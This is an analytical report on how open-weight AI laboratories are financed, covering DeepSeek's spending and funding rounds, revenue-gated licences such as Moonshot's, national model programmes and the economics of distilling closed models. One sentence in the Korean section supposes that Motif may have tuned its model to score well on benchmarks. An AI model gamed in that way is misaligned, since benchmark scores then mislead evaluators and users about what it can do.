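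High-Flyer's income was more than enough to cover DeepSeek's spending on AI infrastructure (rented servers, processors and other computing equipment) in 2025. DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan on it that year, according to figures from The Information cited in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026). In the first seven months of 2026 it spent about 11 billion, more than twice High-Flyer's estimated income for an exceptionally good year.

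DeepSeek's sales covered little of this. In those seven months it had revenue of 475 million yuan, about ten times as much as in all of 2025, and a net loss of 715 million yuan. The loss was much smaller than the 11 billion yuan of spending, probably because DeepSeek bought much of the equipment outright and company accounts spread the cost of a processor over several years. If so, it needed far more cash than the amount it lost.

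### What the $5.6 million paid for

Many people believe that DeepSeek can train a leading model for $5.6 million, which would put one within reach of quite a small trading firm. The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it released in December 2024. Training took 2.788 million processor-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

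Nearly all of these hours went into the main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors, so the work took about 57 days. The $2 is a hypothetical rent, since DeepSeek ran the training on its own cluster.

The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, the purchase of the cluster and the cost of serving users. A laboratory has to test many designs at smaller scale before choosing one to train for two months on 2,048 processors, and it pays for the designs it rejects too. In 2025 alone, DeepSeek spent about 30 times the V3 figure on infrastructure. The $5.6 million is useful for comparing the efficiency of training runs, but it is a very poor guide to how much money an open-weight laboratory needs.

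### Outside money for DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. Its first round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). According to 钛媒体's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO*, Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion, the battery maker CATL and its affiliates about 5 billion, and a national AI investment fund just under 1 billion. Liang's fortune comes largely from High-Flyer, so trading profits may have paid for a good part of this round too.

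The terms were very favourable to Liang, and a company short of cash rarely gets such terms. 黄 reports that most investors have no votes, cannot sell for five years and hold their stakes through partnerships that Liang controls. WireScreen (2026), a firm that traces company ownership, puts his economic interest in DeepSeek's main company at 81.6%. Jiang (2026) writes that Liang repeatedly told investors before the deal that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most things people can.

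A venture investor told Caixin, for *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, that DeepSeek wanted investors so that it could offer shares to keep its staff, as well as pay for better models. Rivals were going public and could pay their researchers in shares with a market price. High-Flyer could pay salaries, but it could not set a market price for DeepSeek's shares.

By August DeepSeek was seeking about 50 billion yuan more, and in September it hired the bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies. 张 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek冲刺IPO，Kimi们可能要重新定价了* that in June the exchange had begun letting AI developers without an established way of making a profit list through a route it had previously used mainly for drug companies. The proposed valuation of 500 billion yuan was about 614 times the revenue DeepSeek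 expected for 2026.

If DeepSeek kept spending at the rate of early 2026, the first round alone would pay for its infrastructure for about 32 months. If spending doubled every year, the money would last less than two years.

### Other trading firms

Few other trading firms seem to have followed High-Flyer. The best known is Ubiquant, another large Chinese quantitative fund, which backs a research group called IQuest. In January 2026, IQuest released a family of open-weight coding models. The largest had 40 billion parameters, one-seventieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

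A quantitative fund already employs people who know how to train models and run clusters, so a project of this size adds modestly to its costs and may help it recruit. DeepSeek is spending far more than that in 2026. More funds may well release small or specialised models, but a fund that wanted to compete with DeepSeek would soon need outside investors too.

### Z.ai and MiniMax on the stock market

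Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their finances are better documented than most. MiniMax publishes open-weight language models and sells a video generator and a companion app. Their prospectuses show that both companies earned little at first. Asia Tech Review's *China’s top AI startups aren’t making much money at all* gives their 2024 revenue as $44.4 million for Z.ai and $30.5 million for MiniMax. That year Z.ai lost about 3 billion yuan, more than nine times its revenue, and MiniMax lost $465 million. Part of MiniMax's loss was a rise in the value of its investors' preferred shares, which counts as a cost under accounting rules although no cash leaves the company.

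The listings raised fairly small sums, $560 million for Z.ai and $620 million for MiniMax, according to China Innovation Watch. In early 2026, DeepSeek spent as much on infrastructure every two and a half months as Z.ai raised in its listing. But a listed company can sell more shares later, and its early investors can get their money out.

Z.ai's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) has since risen from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

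Much of this growth came from selling access to models through an API, which was less profitable than installing them on customers' own machines. Installations provided 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, and ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* describes the public sector as an important source of this work. Z.ai kept 48.8% of installation revenue after direct costs, as 张 reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a summary of an Epoch AI study. But each installation needed its own engineers, so the business was hard to expand. In the first half of 2026, installations provided only 13.5% of Z.ai's revenue. The company had moved towards API sales, where it kept 24.6% of revenue after direct costs.

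MiniMax's consumer apps had an average of 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only about 6% of them paid. After direct costs, MiniMax kept 4.7% of the revenue from these apps, compared with 69.4% of the revenue from selling models to developers and businesses.

### Moonshot and the Western laboratories

鞭牛士 reports that investors valued Moonshot, which is still private, at about $4 billion at the end of 2025 and $50 billion in August 2026, when its annualised revenue was around $1 billion. Some of its backers also compete with it. Tencent has invested in all five of the Chinese laboratories that WireScreen studied and Alibaba in three, although both companies develop their own strong models. Alibaba gets some of this money back because laboratories rent a lot of computing from cloud companies.

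The French company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts Mistral's annualised revenue below $1 billion in late 2025, along with that of every other developer that specialises in models except OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two American start-ups raised large sums with even less to sell. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, before it had a product, and later launched a paid service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion that October on a plan to build open-weight frontier models in the United States. Nvidia invested in both, and can gain from selling them processors even if its stakes in them lose value.

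### A tenth of the American leaders' revenue

*Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, is the most thorough comparison so far of how Chinese and American AI companies pay for their expansion. It puts the combined annualised revenue of seven Chinese developers at $10.7 billion between March and August. OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion.

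The seven include ByteDance and Kuaishou, which earn their AI revenue mainly from closed models. ByteDance accounts for about $4 billion of the total. The four independent Chinese laboratories that specialise in open-weight models had about $4 billion between them, or 4% of the revenue of the two American companies.

The table combines Rhodium's estimates as reported by China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) and by 鞭牛士. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Revenue multiplied by gross margin is roughly what remains each year for research, training and salaries.

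| Company | Annualised revenue | Gross margin | Left for research and other costs | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% | $0.5 billion | 46 |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | — | — | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | $0.1 billion | — |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 45% | $0.2 billion | 163 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | $42 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | — | — | 34 |

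Anthropic has about 36 times Z.ai's revenue but about 90 times as much money left over. Z.ai's low prices are a large part of the reason. In July, a million output tokens cost $0.87 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, $4.40 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, $15 with Kimi K3 and $50 with Anthropic's Fable, according to Fortune (2026).

These estimates are rough, but the uncertainties are far too small to explain a tenfold gap. Anthropic counts sales through cloud platforms in full, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger than OpenAI's. Annualised figures also exaggerate the size of a company whose sales have only just jumped. Rhodium estimates DeepSeek's revenue at $500 million and Epoch AI estimates it at $1 billion, but DeepSeek itself expected only 814 million yuan (about $120 million) for the whole of 2026. Its price increases in August may explain some of the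 difference.

### Popular models, other companies' sales

The laboratories' models are much more popular than their revenue suggests. Lindy, an AI start-up with 25 employees, had been paying more for API access than for its staff. In June it switched from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 and said its inference costs fell by about 95%, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Even if DeepSeek received everything Lindy now spends on inference, it would earn only about a twentieth of what Anthropic lost.

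Often the developer doesn't receive even that. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published its weights. A day later, twelve other companies were selling it. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on the marketplace fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model grew by 17% over the same period, but Z.ai's daily volume fell by 70%.

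OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so this is probably an extreme case. But Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on running its models.

### How a revenue-gated licence works

Moonshot is trying to collect some of the other 92% through a revenue-gated licence, which it introduced with the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it sells access to models and its group has earned more than $20 million in any twelve consecutive months. Moonshot kept this requirement for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

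As with Amazon's Ergo, all of the group's revenue counts, so a hosting provider with $25 million of revenue needs an agreement even if only $1 million comes from Kimi. A bank with $50 billion of revenue can run the model for its own staff without paying, because it doesn't sell model access. A large host can't avoid the requirement by fine-tuning Kimi and selling the result, because the K3 licence, as quoted by Willison, requires the agreement before use of the model "or its derivative works for any commercial purpose".

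The licence sets no price, so Moonshot negotiates with each company. According to Reuters, it was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google made from services based on K3. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot, and the American cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement, though neither has published its percentage. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT reported that Alibaba was planning similar terms for its next large model, Qwen3.8 Max. Z.ai has reportedly agreed to share revenue with several cloud providers, including Amazon, which added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock in October.

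In July, Goldman Sachs analysts called this approach "paid weights". They expected Chinese laboratories to charge cloud platforms for hosting their models, while everyone else could still download them (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026), a commentary in Caixin Global, proposes charging overseas cloud platforms in particular. This would protect Chinese companies that build on the models, but foreign platforms have alternatives such as Amazon's Ergo.

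A licence fee can also raise the prices hosts charge. A host that was selling at cost and must now pay 30% of its sales to the developer has to raise its price by 43% to break even (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). That gives the developer more room to charge a profitable price itself. Willison found K3 on sale from seven providers at launch, most charging the same $3 per million input tokens. The licence may have discouraged a price war, but another possible reason is that few companies have the hardware to run such a large model.

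### Can Moonshot enforce it?

It is uncertain whether Moonshot could enforce its licence. A copyright licence gives permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. American copyright law generally requires a human author, and an automated training process produces the weights, so a court might decide that nobody owns the copyright in them. Moonshot could still argue that anyone who downloaded the model had accepted a contract, but a host that got the files from somebody else might not have accepted one.

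Moonshot would also have to find out who was using the model and how much they earned. This is easy with Amazon or Microsoft, which advertise the models they host, but much harder with a company that fine-tunes Kimi, renames it and sells it as its own.

Large cloud companies still have good reasons to pay. A lawsuit could cost more than the fee, and a host on good terms with Moonshot may get help running the model or early access to the next one. Amazon would also find it awkward to challenge the rule, because its own licence for Ergo has the same $20 million threshold. The agreements companies have already signed suggest that the terms work reasonably well with big, visible hosts, but they probably don't work with small or secretive ones.

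American policy is a bigger risk to this income than copyright is. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that Moonshot began asking for payments while the US government was debating how to block or discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. The government can't recall copies of the weights, but it could order a few American cloud companies to stop paying Moonshot.

### What the fees could bring in

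DeepSeek's MIT licence doesn't let it charge hosts, but its figures can be used to estimate how much a licence fee could raise. If its $71 million of revenue from January to July came entirely from selling access, and was 8% of what customers spent on its models, they spent about $890 million in total, including about $820 million with other companies. A 30% fee on that $820 million would bring in about $245 million, more than three times DeepSeek's own sales. Together with those sales, it would cover about a fifth of the $1.6 billion that DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in those months.

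The real amount would be lower, because small hosts would be exempt, others would avoid paying, and some customers would leave when prices rose. Large American companies, which spend the most, still mainly buy closed models. Menlo Ventures, an American investment firm, surveyed nearly 400 people in charge of AI at US companies, with combined AI spending of over $4 billion. 凤凰网科技 reports that open models received only 4% of enterprise spending on models, and that 61% of that 4% went to Kimi. If these shares applied to the full $4 billion, Kimi would receive about $98 million, and a 30% fee on all of it would be worth $29 million a year.

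### Which money can grow with training costs?

Of the three sources, trading profits are the least likely to keep up with laboratories' spending. If DeepSeek continued at the pace of early 2026, it would spend about 16 times as much on infrastructure as in 2025. No hedge fund can plan for its profits to grow that much, and a bad year in the markets could cut them sharply just when a laboratory needed to buy processors.

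Investors have kept up so far. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 鞭牛士. But these laboratories are competing with companies that can raise money on the same scale or larger and have far more revenue. Going by Rhodium's estimates, Anthropic would have more than $27 billion left in a year after paying the direct costs of serving its customers.

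Rhodium concludes that further expansion in China probably depends on the stock market, and expects state investment to go mainly to chips rather than to these laboratories. A fall in share prices would hurt DeepSeek less than the others, because it has already collected billions of dollars from investors who can't sell for five years and mostly can't vote. Z.ai and MiniMax would have to sell new shares at lower prices, and Moonshot would be trying to list at a bad time.

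In the long run the laboratories need higher margins as well as more customers. DeepSeek's 2026 rate of spending on infrastructure is about $2.8 billion a year. To match that from its 26% gross margin, Z.ai would need almost $11 billion of annual revenue, six times what it has now. At Anthropic's 65% margin it would need $4.3 billion. A dollar in licence fees is worth almost as much to Z.ai as four dollars of its own sales, because the host pays for the processors and the developer keeps nearly all of the fee.

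## What do governments pay for?

A government can pay for an open-weight model without needing to earn the money back. Several do so through sovereign model programmes, which use public money, computing time or data to produce a model that the country can run and change without a foreign supplier's permission. Most of these programmes publish their weights. Their budgets are small compared with those of the leading laboratories, and so far their models have been well behind the frontier.

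### What a state hopes to buy

Governments pay mainly for independence from foreign AI providers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fear of losing access to foreign models has sped up Seoul's plans for a system to defend critical infrastructure.

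A downloaded model already gives a state much of this protection. Nobody can take Kimi K3 away from a ministry that has a copy. But the copy will become outdated, and no laboratory has to publish its next model. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2028 who has to keep all data in-house and is stuck with a 2027 model because nobody has released a newer one that is good enough. A sovereign programme insures against this by keeping a team in the country that can train the next model, but it looks like a waste of money as long as Chinese laboratories keep releasing better models.

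States also pay for things that companies have little reason to make. Apertus, the Swiss national model, was trained on more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents on its own systems (EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*). Researchers benefit too, because Apertus was released with its training data and code. One group at EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne, used it as the base for a medical model that others can reproduce from scratch.

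Other governments care more about industry or prestige. Japan's Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, is building models for robots and factories. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then among the largest open-weight language models. The release gave the United Arab Emirates a reputation in AI that few countries of its size have.

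### Switzerland, South Korea and India

Apertus is cheap and runs on Alps, a public supercomputer that Switzerland also uses for other science. EPFL's *Apertus* lists an investment of more than 10 million processor-hours, plus money from the ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities. Those hours would cost about $20 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own processors. A blog post, *Apertus why fully open matters more* (2026), puts the initial grant at another 20 million francs.

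Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Swiss team behind Apertus, told CSCS (2026), the national supercomputing centre, that the model is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads in the first year. Some early users called the model "unusable". Version 1.5, from July 2026, is better but still weak on important tasks.

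In 2025 South Korea began a competition to build a national model, aiming for about 95% of the performance of the world's best models. The government chose five teams from fifteen applicants, gave them processors and training data, and planned to drop the weakest every six months. Kan and colleagues put the total public budget at about $350 million.

Korea interprets independence strictly. Teams may copy a foreign model's design, but they have to train every part themselves. The government disqualified the internet company Naver for using components from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound, even though Naver said it could replace those components at any time.

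Motif 3 has the best score of any Korean model, although its developer, Motif Technologies, has fewer than 30 employees and spent only about $15 million on computing for it, including experiments. The model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026, ahead of Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the strongest American open-weight models at the time. The government then eliminated Motif because it came last with both the expert judges and the users. Kan and colleagues think this was a mistake, since the users knew which company had made each model and may have preferred famous names. Or Motif may have trained its model to do well on the benchmarks, and the users may have noticed. Without blind tests, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

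Even a score of 47 was far below the target. mt.co.kr's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports that the leading closed models scored 61 to 63 that month, and the ministry calculated that a Korean model would have needed more than 57 to meet the target.

So in October the government announced a second programme. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from 2027 and will require companies to match the money. Most of the government's investment will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and the rest will go to training data. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. The older competition will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) cites Lee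 Seong-yeob of Korea University, who said that if the new programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably use its model and ignore the one from the older competition.

India's results are more modest. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of $1.1 billion, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, though this pays for much more than one model. The start-up Sarvam used the Mission's processors to train two models entirely in India and published them under the Apache 2.0 licence. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports that the larger one has 106 billion parameters and scores 18 on the Intelligence Index. Sarvam's previous model, built on one of Mistral's, scored 8.

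Some public grants for open models are small. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data and code, and Nvidia added $77 million. OpenEuroLLM, which aims to cover all official EU languages, has a budget of about €37 million. These sums are enough to support research and language coverage, but no longer enough to keep up with Moonshot or DeepSeek.

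### Europe's processors

Most European public money for AI is going into computing rather than models. In July 2026 the EU invited companies to bid for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The EU is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion is committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

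Even the full €30 billion looks too small for seven sites with 100,000 chips each. It works out at about €43,000 ($49,000) per chip, including the building and the power supply, while Korea is budgeting about $290,000 for each of its Vera Rubin processors. The Korean figure presumably includes much more than the hardware, perhaps years of running costs, but a sixfold difference suggests that Europe will need more money or fewer chips.

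On 2 December 2026, seven European countries also launched a shared non-profit laboratory in Paris, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a way to advance sovereign AI research. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), while governments contribute computing time. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports that this time amounts to 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. EFAI plans to study new kinds of AI, such as models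 of the physical world. That is sensible for a laboratory too small to compete on scale, but the research may not produce a general language model that anyone would download instead of Kimi.

### Could any of them reach the frontier?

The table lists the programmes by budget. The index scores come from different months, so small differences would mean little, but the differences here are large enough to matter.

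| Programme | Money | Computing | Model | Openness | Intelligence Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Reportedly 20 million francs, plus computing | Over 10 million processor-hours | Apertus 1.5 | Full release | — | EPFL; CSCS |
| National competition, South Korea | About $350 million | 1,000 B200 processors per remaining team | Motif 3 | Open weights | 47 | Kan and colleagues; mt.co.kr |
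| IndiaAI Mission, India | $1.1 billion | — | Sarvam 105B | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | 18 | Sacra; Artificial Analysis |
| EFAI, seven European countries | Over €1 billion | 100 million processor-hours a year | None yet | Open research planned | — | Telecompaper; Le Fil IA |
| Frontier project, South Korea | $3.5 billion, plus matching private money | 10,000 Vera Rubin processors | None yet | — | — | Nam |

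The best open-weight model of any origin was three points behind the leading closed model on this index on 1 September, according to Mozilla. Motif 3 was 16 points behind the leader. A country that wants a good model soon can therefore download one that is much better than Motif 3.

Money explains much of this. DeepSeek alone was spending about $2.8 billion a year on infrastructure in 2026. By Rhodium's estimates, Anthropic had about $3.5 billion left every month after the direct costs of serving its customers, as much as the Korean government plans to spend on its whole frontier project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the most expensive training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the largest cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. On these projections,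 Korea could just about pay for one leading training run in 2027, but its processor budget would buy only about a quarter of the leading cluster.

Korea still has a reasonable chance of reaching the level of the best Chinese open-weight models, its stated target. If its funding is matched one for one, the project would have about $7 billion, equal to two and a half years of DeepSeek's infrastructure spending, and Motif has shown that Korean engineers can achieve a lot with very few resources. But the Chinese laboratories will have better models by then. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University makes the same complaint about the older competition, which originally aimed to produce a frontier model: "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

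If Korea succeeds, it may not give the model away. The government is buying shares in the project so that the public can benefit from the returns, which gives it a reason to charge for the model. None of the other programmes in the table is likely to get near the frontier. Apertus doesn't need to, because a canton can translate its documents well with a model that is behind the frontier.

### China

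Companies make China's best open-weight models, and no single state programme paid for them. The government helps these companies in several ways, but the evidence is much better for some kinds of help than for others.

State investment is the easiest form of government support to document. China's national AI fund put just under 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, about 2% of the total. Funds belonging to several city governments invested in Z.ai in 2025. Shanghai's stock exchange also helps AI developers through looser listing rules.

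Subsidised computing is harder to measure. Several cities issue vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented processors, and some provinces offer data centres cheap electricity. Knowing that a scheme exists isn't enough to work out how much a particular laboratory got from it, so any estimate of the state's share of the cost of training Kimi or GLM is a guess. National totals don't help much either. The Stanford AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but Brookings warns that the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs.

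The claim that official encouragement makes Chinese companies release their weights is also only an inference. President Xi's call for open source in 2026 came about eighteen months after DeepSeek published R1. The government evidently tolerates closed models, since Alibaba and ByteDance both sell them. Encouragement probably makes a release safer and more prestigious for a company that already has commercial reasons for it. It is unclear whether encouragement alone would be enough to keep companies releasing weights if those reasons disappeared.

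### Sharing the cost between countries

The argument for a pooled programme is that countries can share the fixed cost of training. Ten countries that split the $2.8 billion training run projected for 2027 would pay $280 million each, less than Korea's budget for its competition. Abecassis and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose such a partnership for mid-sized economies. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the talent available to the partnership, because it would include, for example, a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California.

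They also explain why downloading other people's models isn't enough. Licences can forbid some uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military work, and security agencies may stop the release of powerful models, which would leave everyone else further behind. The strength of this case depends on the lag, which the memo puts at three months in one place and more than six in another. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that a country's strategy should depend on two variables, the speed of progress and the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a country usually gains more from using AI well than from building it.

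Supporters disagree about the design. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* proposes a laboratory modelled on the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing, and a column in the Dhaka Courier suggests that such a laboratory should train a family of open-source base models. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* argues that a competitive European project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units. Each unit contains two graphics processors, so EFAI's computing time amounts to less than 3% of that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States and its allies that would promise to buy the next generation of chips. This would solve the problem of scale, but the allies would still depend on the United States.

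The members would have to keep paying for new models, because a model loses its lead within months, whereas Airbus can sell a successful aircraft design for decades. They would also have to agree quickly, and European governments already argue about which country gets the data centres and the jobs. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five gigafactories by 2027, but the EU only began taking bids in July 2026.

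Brookings also argues that Chinese open-weight models are so cheap and so close to the frontier that there is little commercial reason to spend billions on another general model. It adds that the United States could respond to a rival project by restricting sales of the chips that project needs. Japan's Noetra, for example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings therefore recommends that countries share the largest training runs and data centres, concentrate on industrial uses such as hospitals and power grids, and use foreign open-weight models where that is safe.

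A pooled laboratory might not add to the supply of open weights. If its models became powerful enough to worry security agencies, its members would face the same pressure to keep them private that Abecassis and colleagues expect in the United States and China. Member governments would be paying mainly for guaranteed access, which they would have whether or not the weights were released.

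## How much do open-weight models owe to distillation from closed ones?

Chinese laboratories have stayed only months behind American companies that have far more revenue and, because of export controls, better chips. Closed developers and American officials put much of this down to distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories had about 190 million exchanges with its Claude models between March and July 2026. Nobody seems to have measured how much these exchanges improved the laboratories' own models.

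### How distillation works

A laboratory that wants to distil a model first collects prompts. It can take them from public question sets, write new ones or reuse its own customers' conversations. It sends the prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. If it can, it also saves the reasoning that the teacher writes out before each final answer. It then filters the results, for example by running code against tests, checking solutions to maths problems or asking another model to grade the answers. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved text one token at a time.

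Most distillation is routine. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that synthetic data from distillation is arguably the most useful everyday method for improving models. Closed developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor secretly distils those models against their terms of use.

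The original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, uses more than the teacher's text. Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with", and the teacher gives "food" a probability of 60%, "water" 35% and "milk" 5%. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, the loss at that position is:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

This is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. (Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that the unlikely tokens count for more.) A customer of a closed service usually sees only the word the teacher picked. If that was "food", the loss is the ordinary one for training on text:

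L = −log q(food)

The student learns that "food" was a good choice, but not that "water" was nearly as good. The newsletter Deep Learning With The Wolf points out that text is still informative in large amounts. If the laboratory asked the same question thousands of times, the teacher would answer "food" about 60% of the time, and the average of the second loss would approach the first. But the laboratory would have to pay for thousands of answers to get the information in one list of probabilities. With an open-weight teacher, anyone can compute the full list.

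### Who pays for what

A laboratory that wants 800,000 good examples and expects to throw away half of what it collects would need 1.6 million answers. Lambert assumes in Interconnects that an exchange has 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At 15,000 tokens each, the laboratory would have to buy 24 billion. The table uses July 2026 prices for the closed models and the December price for Ergo, and leaves out the small cost of sending the questions.

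| Teacher | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable (closed) | $50 | $1.2 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $30 | $720,000 |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight) | $3 | $72,000 |

Training on the answers is cheap by comparison. If the laboratory makes three passes through the 12 billion tokens it kept, it needs about 6,800 processor-hours at the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, or $14,000 at $2 an hour. A student model with three times as many active parameters as V3 would cost roughly three times as much to train.

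The follower mainly saves the cost of finding out what works. The closed developer has already paid specialists, built practice tasks and run failed experiments, and the follower gets examples of what worked. In return, the closed developer receives its usual price. At the 65% gross margin Rhodium estimates for Anthropic, it would keep about $780,000 of the $1.2 million, which is trivial next to its research costs. It may receive even less if, as US agencies allege, Chinese companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers (Associated Press, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

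A lab that distills from a closed model still has to pay to train a strong base model, run its own experiments and serve its users. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek spent over a thousand times as much on infrastructure as the most expensive set of answers in the table would cost.

### How much does it help?

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless their training data contained many similar tasks. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but often got the facts wrong. Starting from a better base model helped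 far more than adding imitation data.

Distillation worked much better when the teacher's full reasoning was available. For its R1 paper in January 2025, DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. It also took one base model, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, and trained it with reinforcement learning instead. These are the results, in per cent:

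| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation closed 78% of the gap between a small model trained with reinforcement learning alone and R1 in mathematics, 66% in programming, and 43% in science, which depends more on knowledge that a small model may lack. This shows how quickly a small student can learn from a much larger teacher. It is weaker evidence about Kimi K3, because K3 is a large model and the full reasoning of its alleged teachers is hidden.

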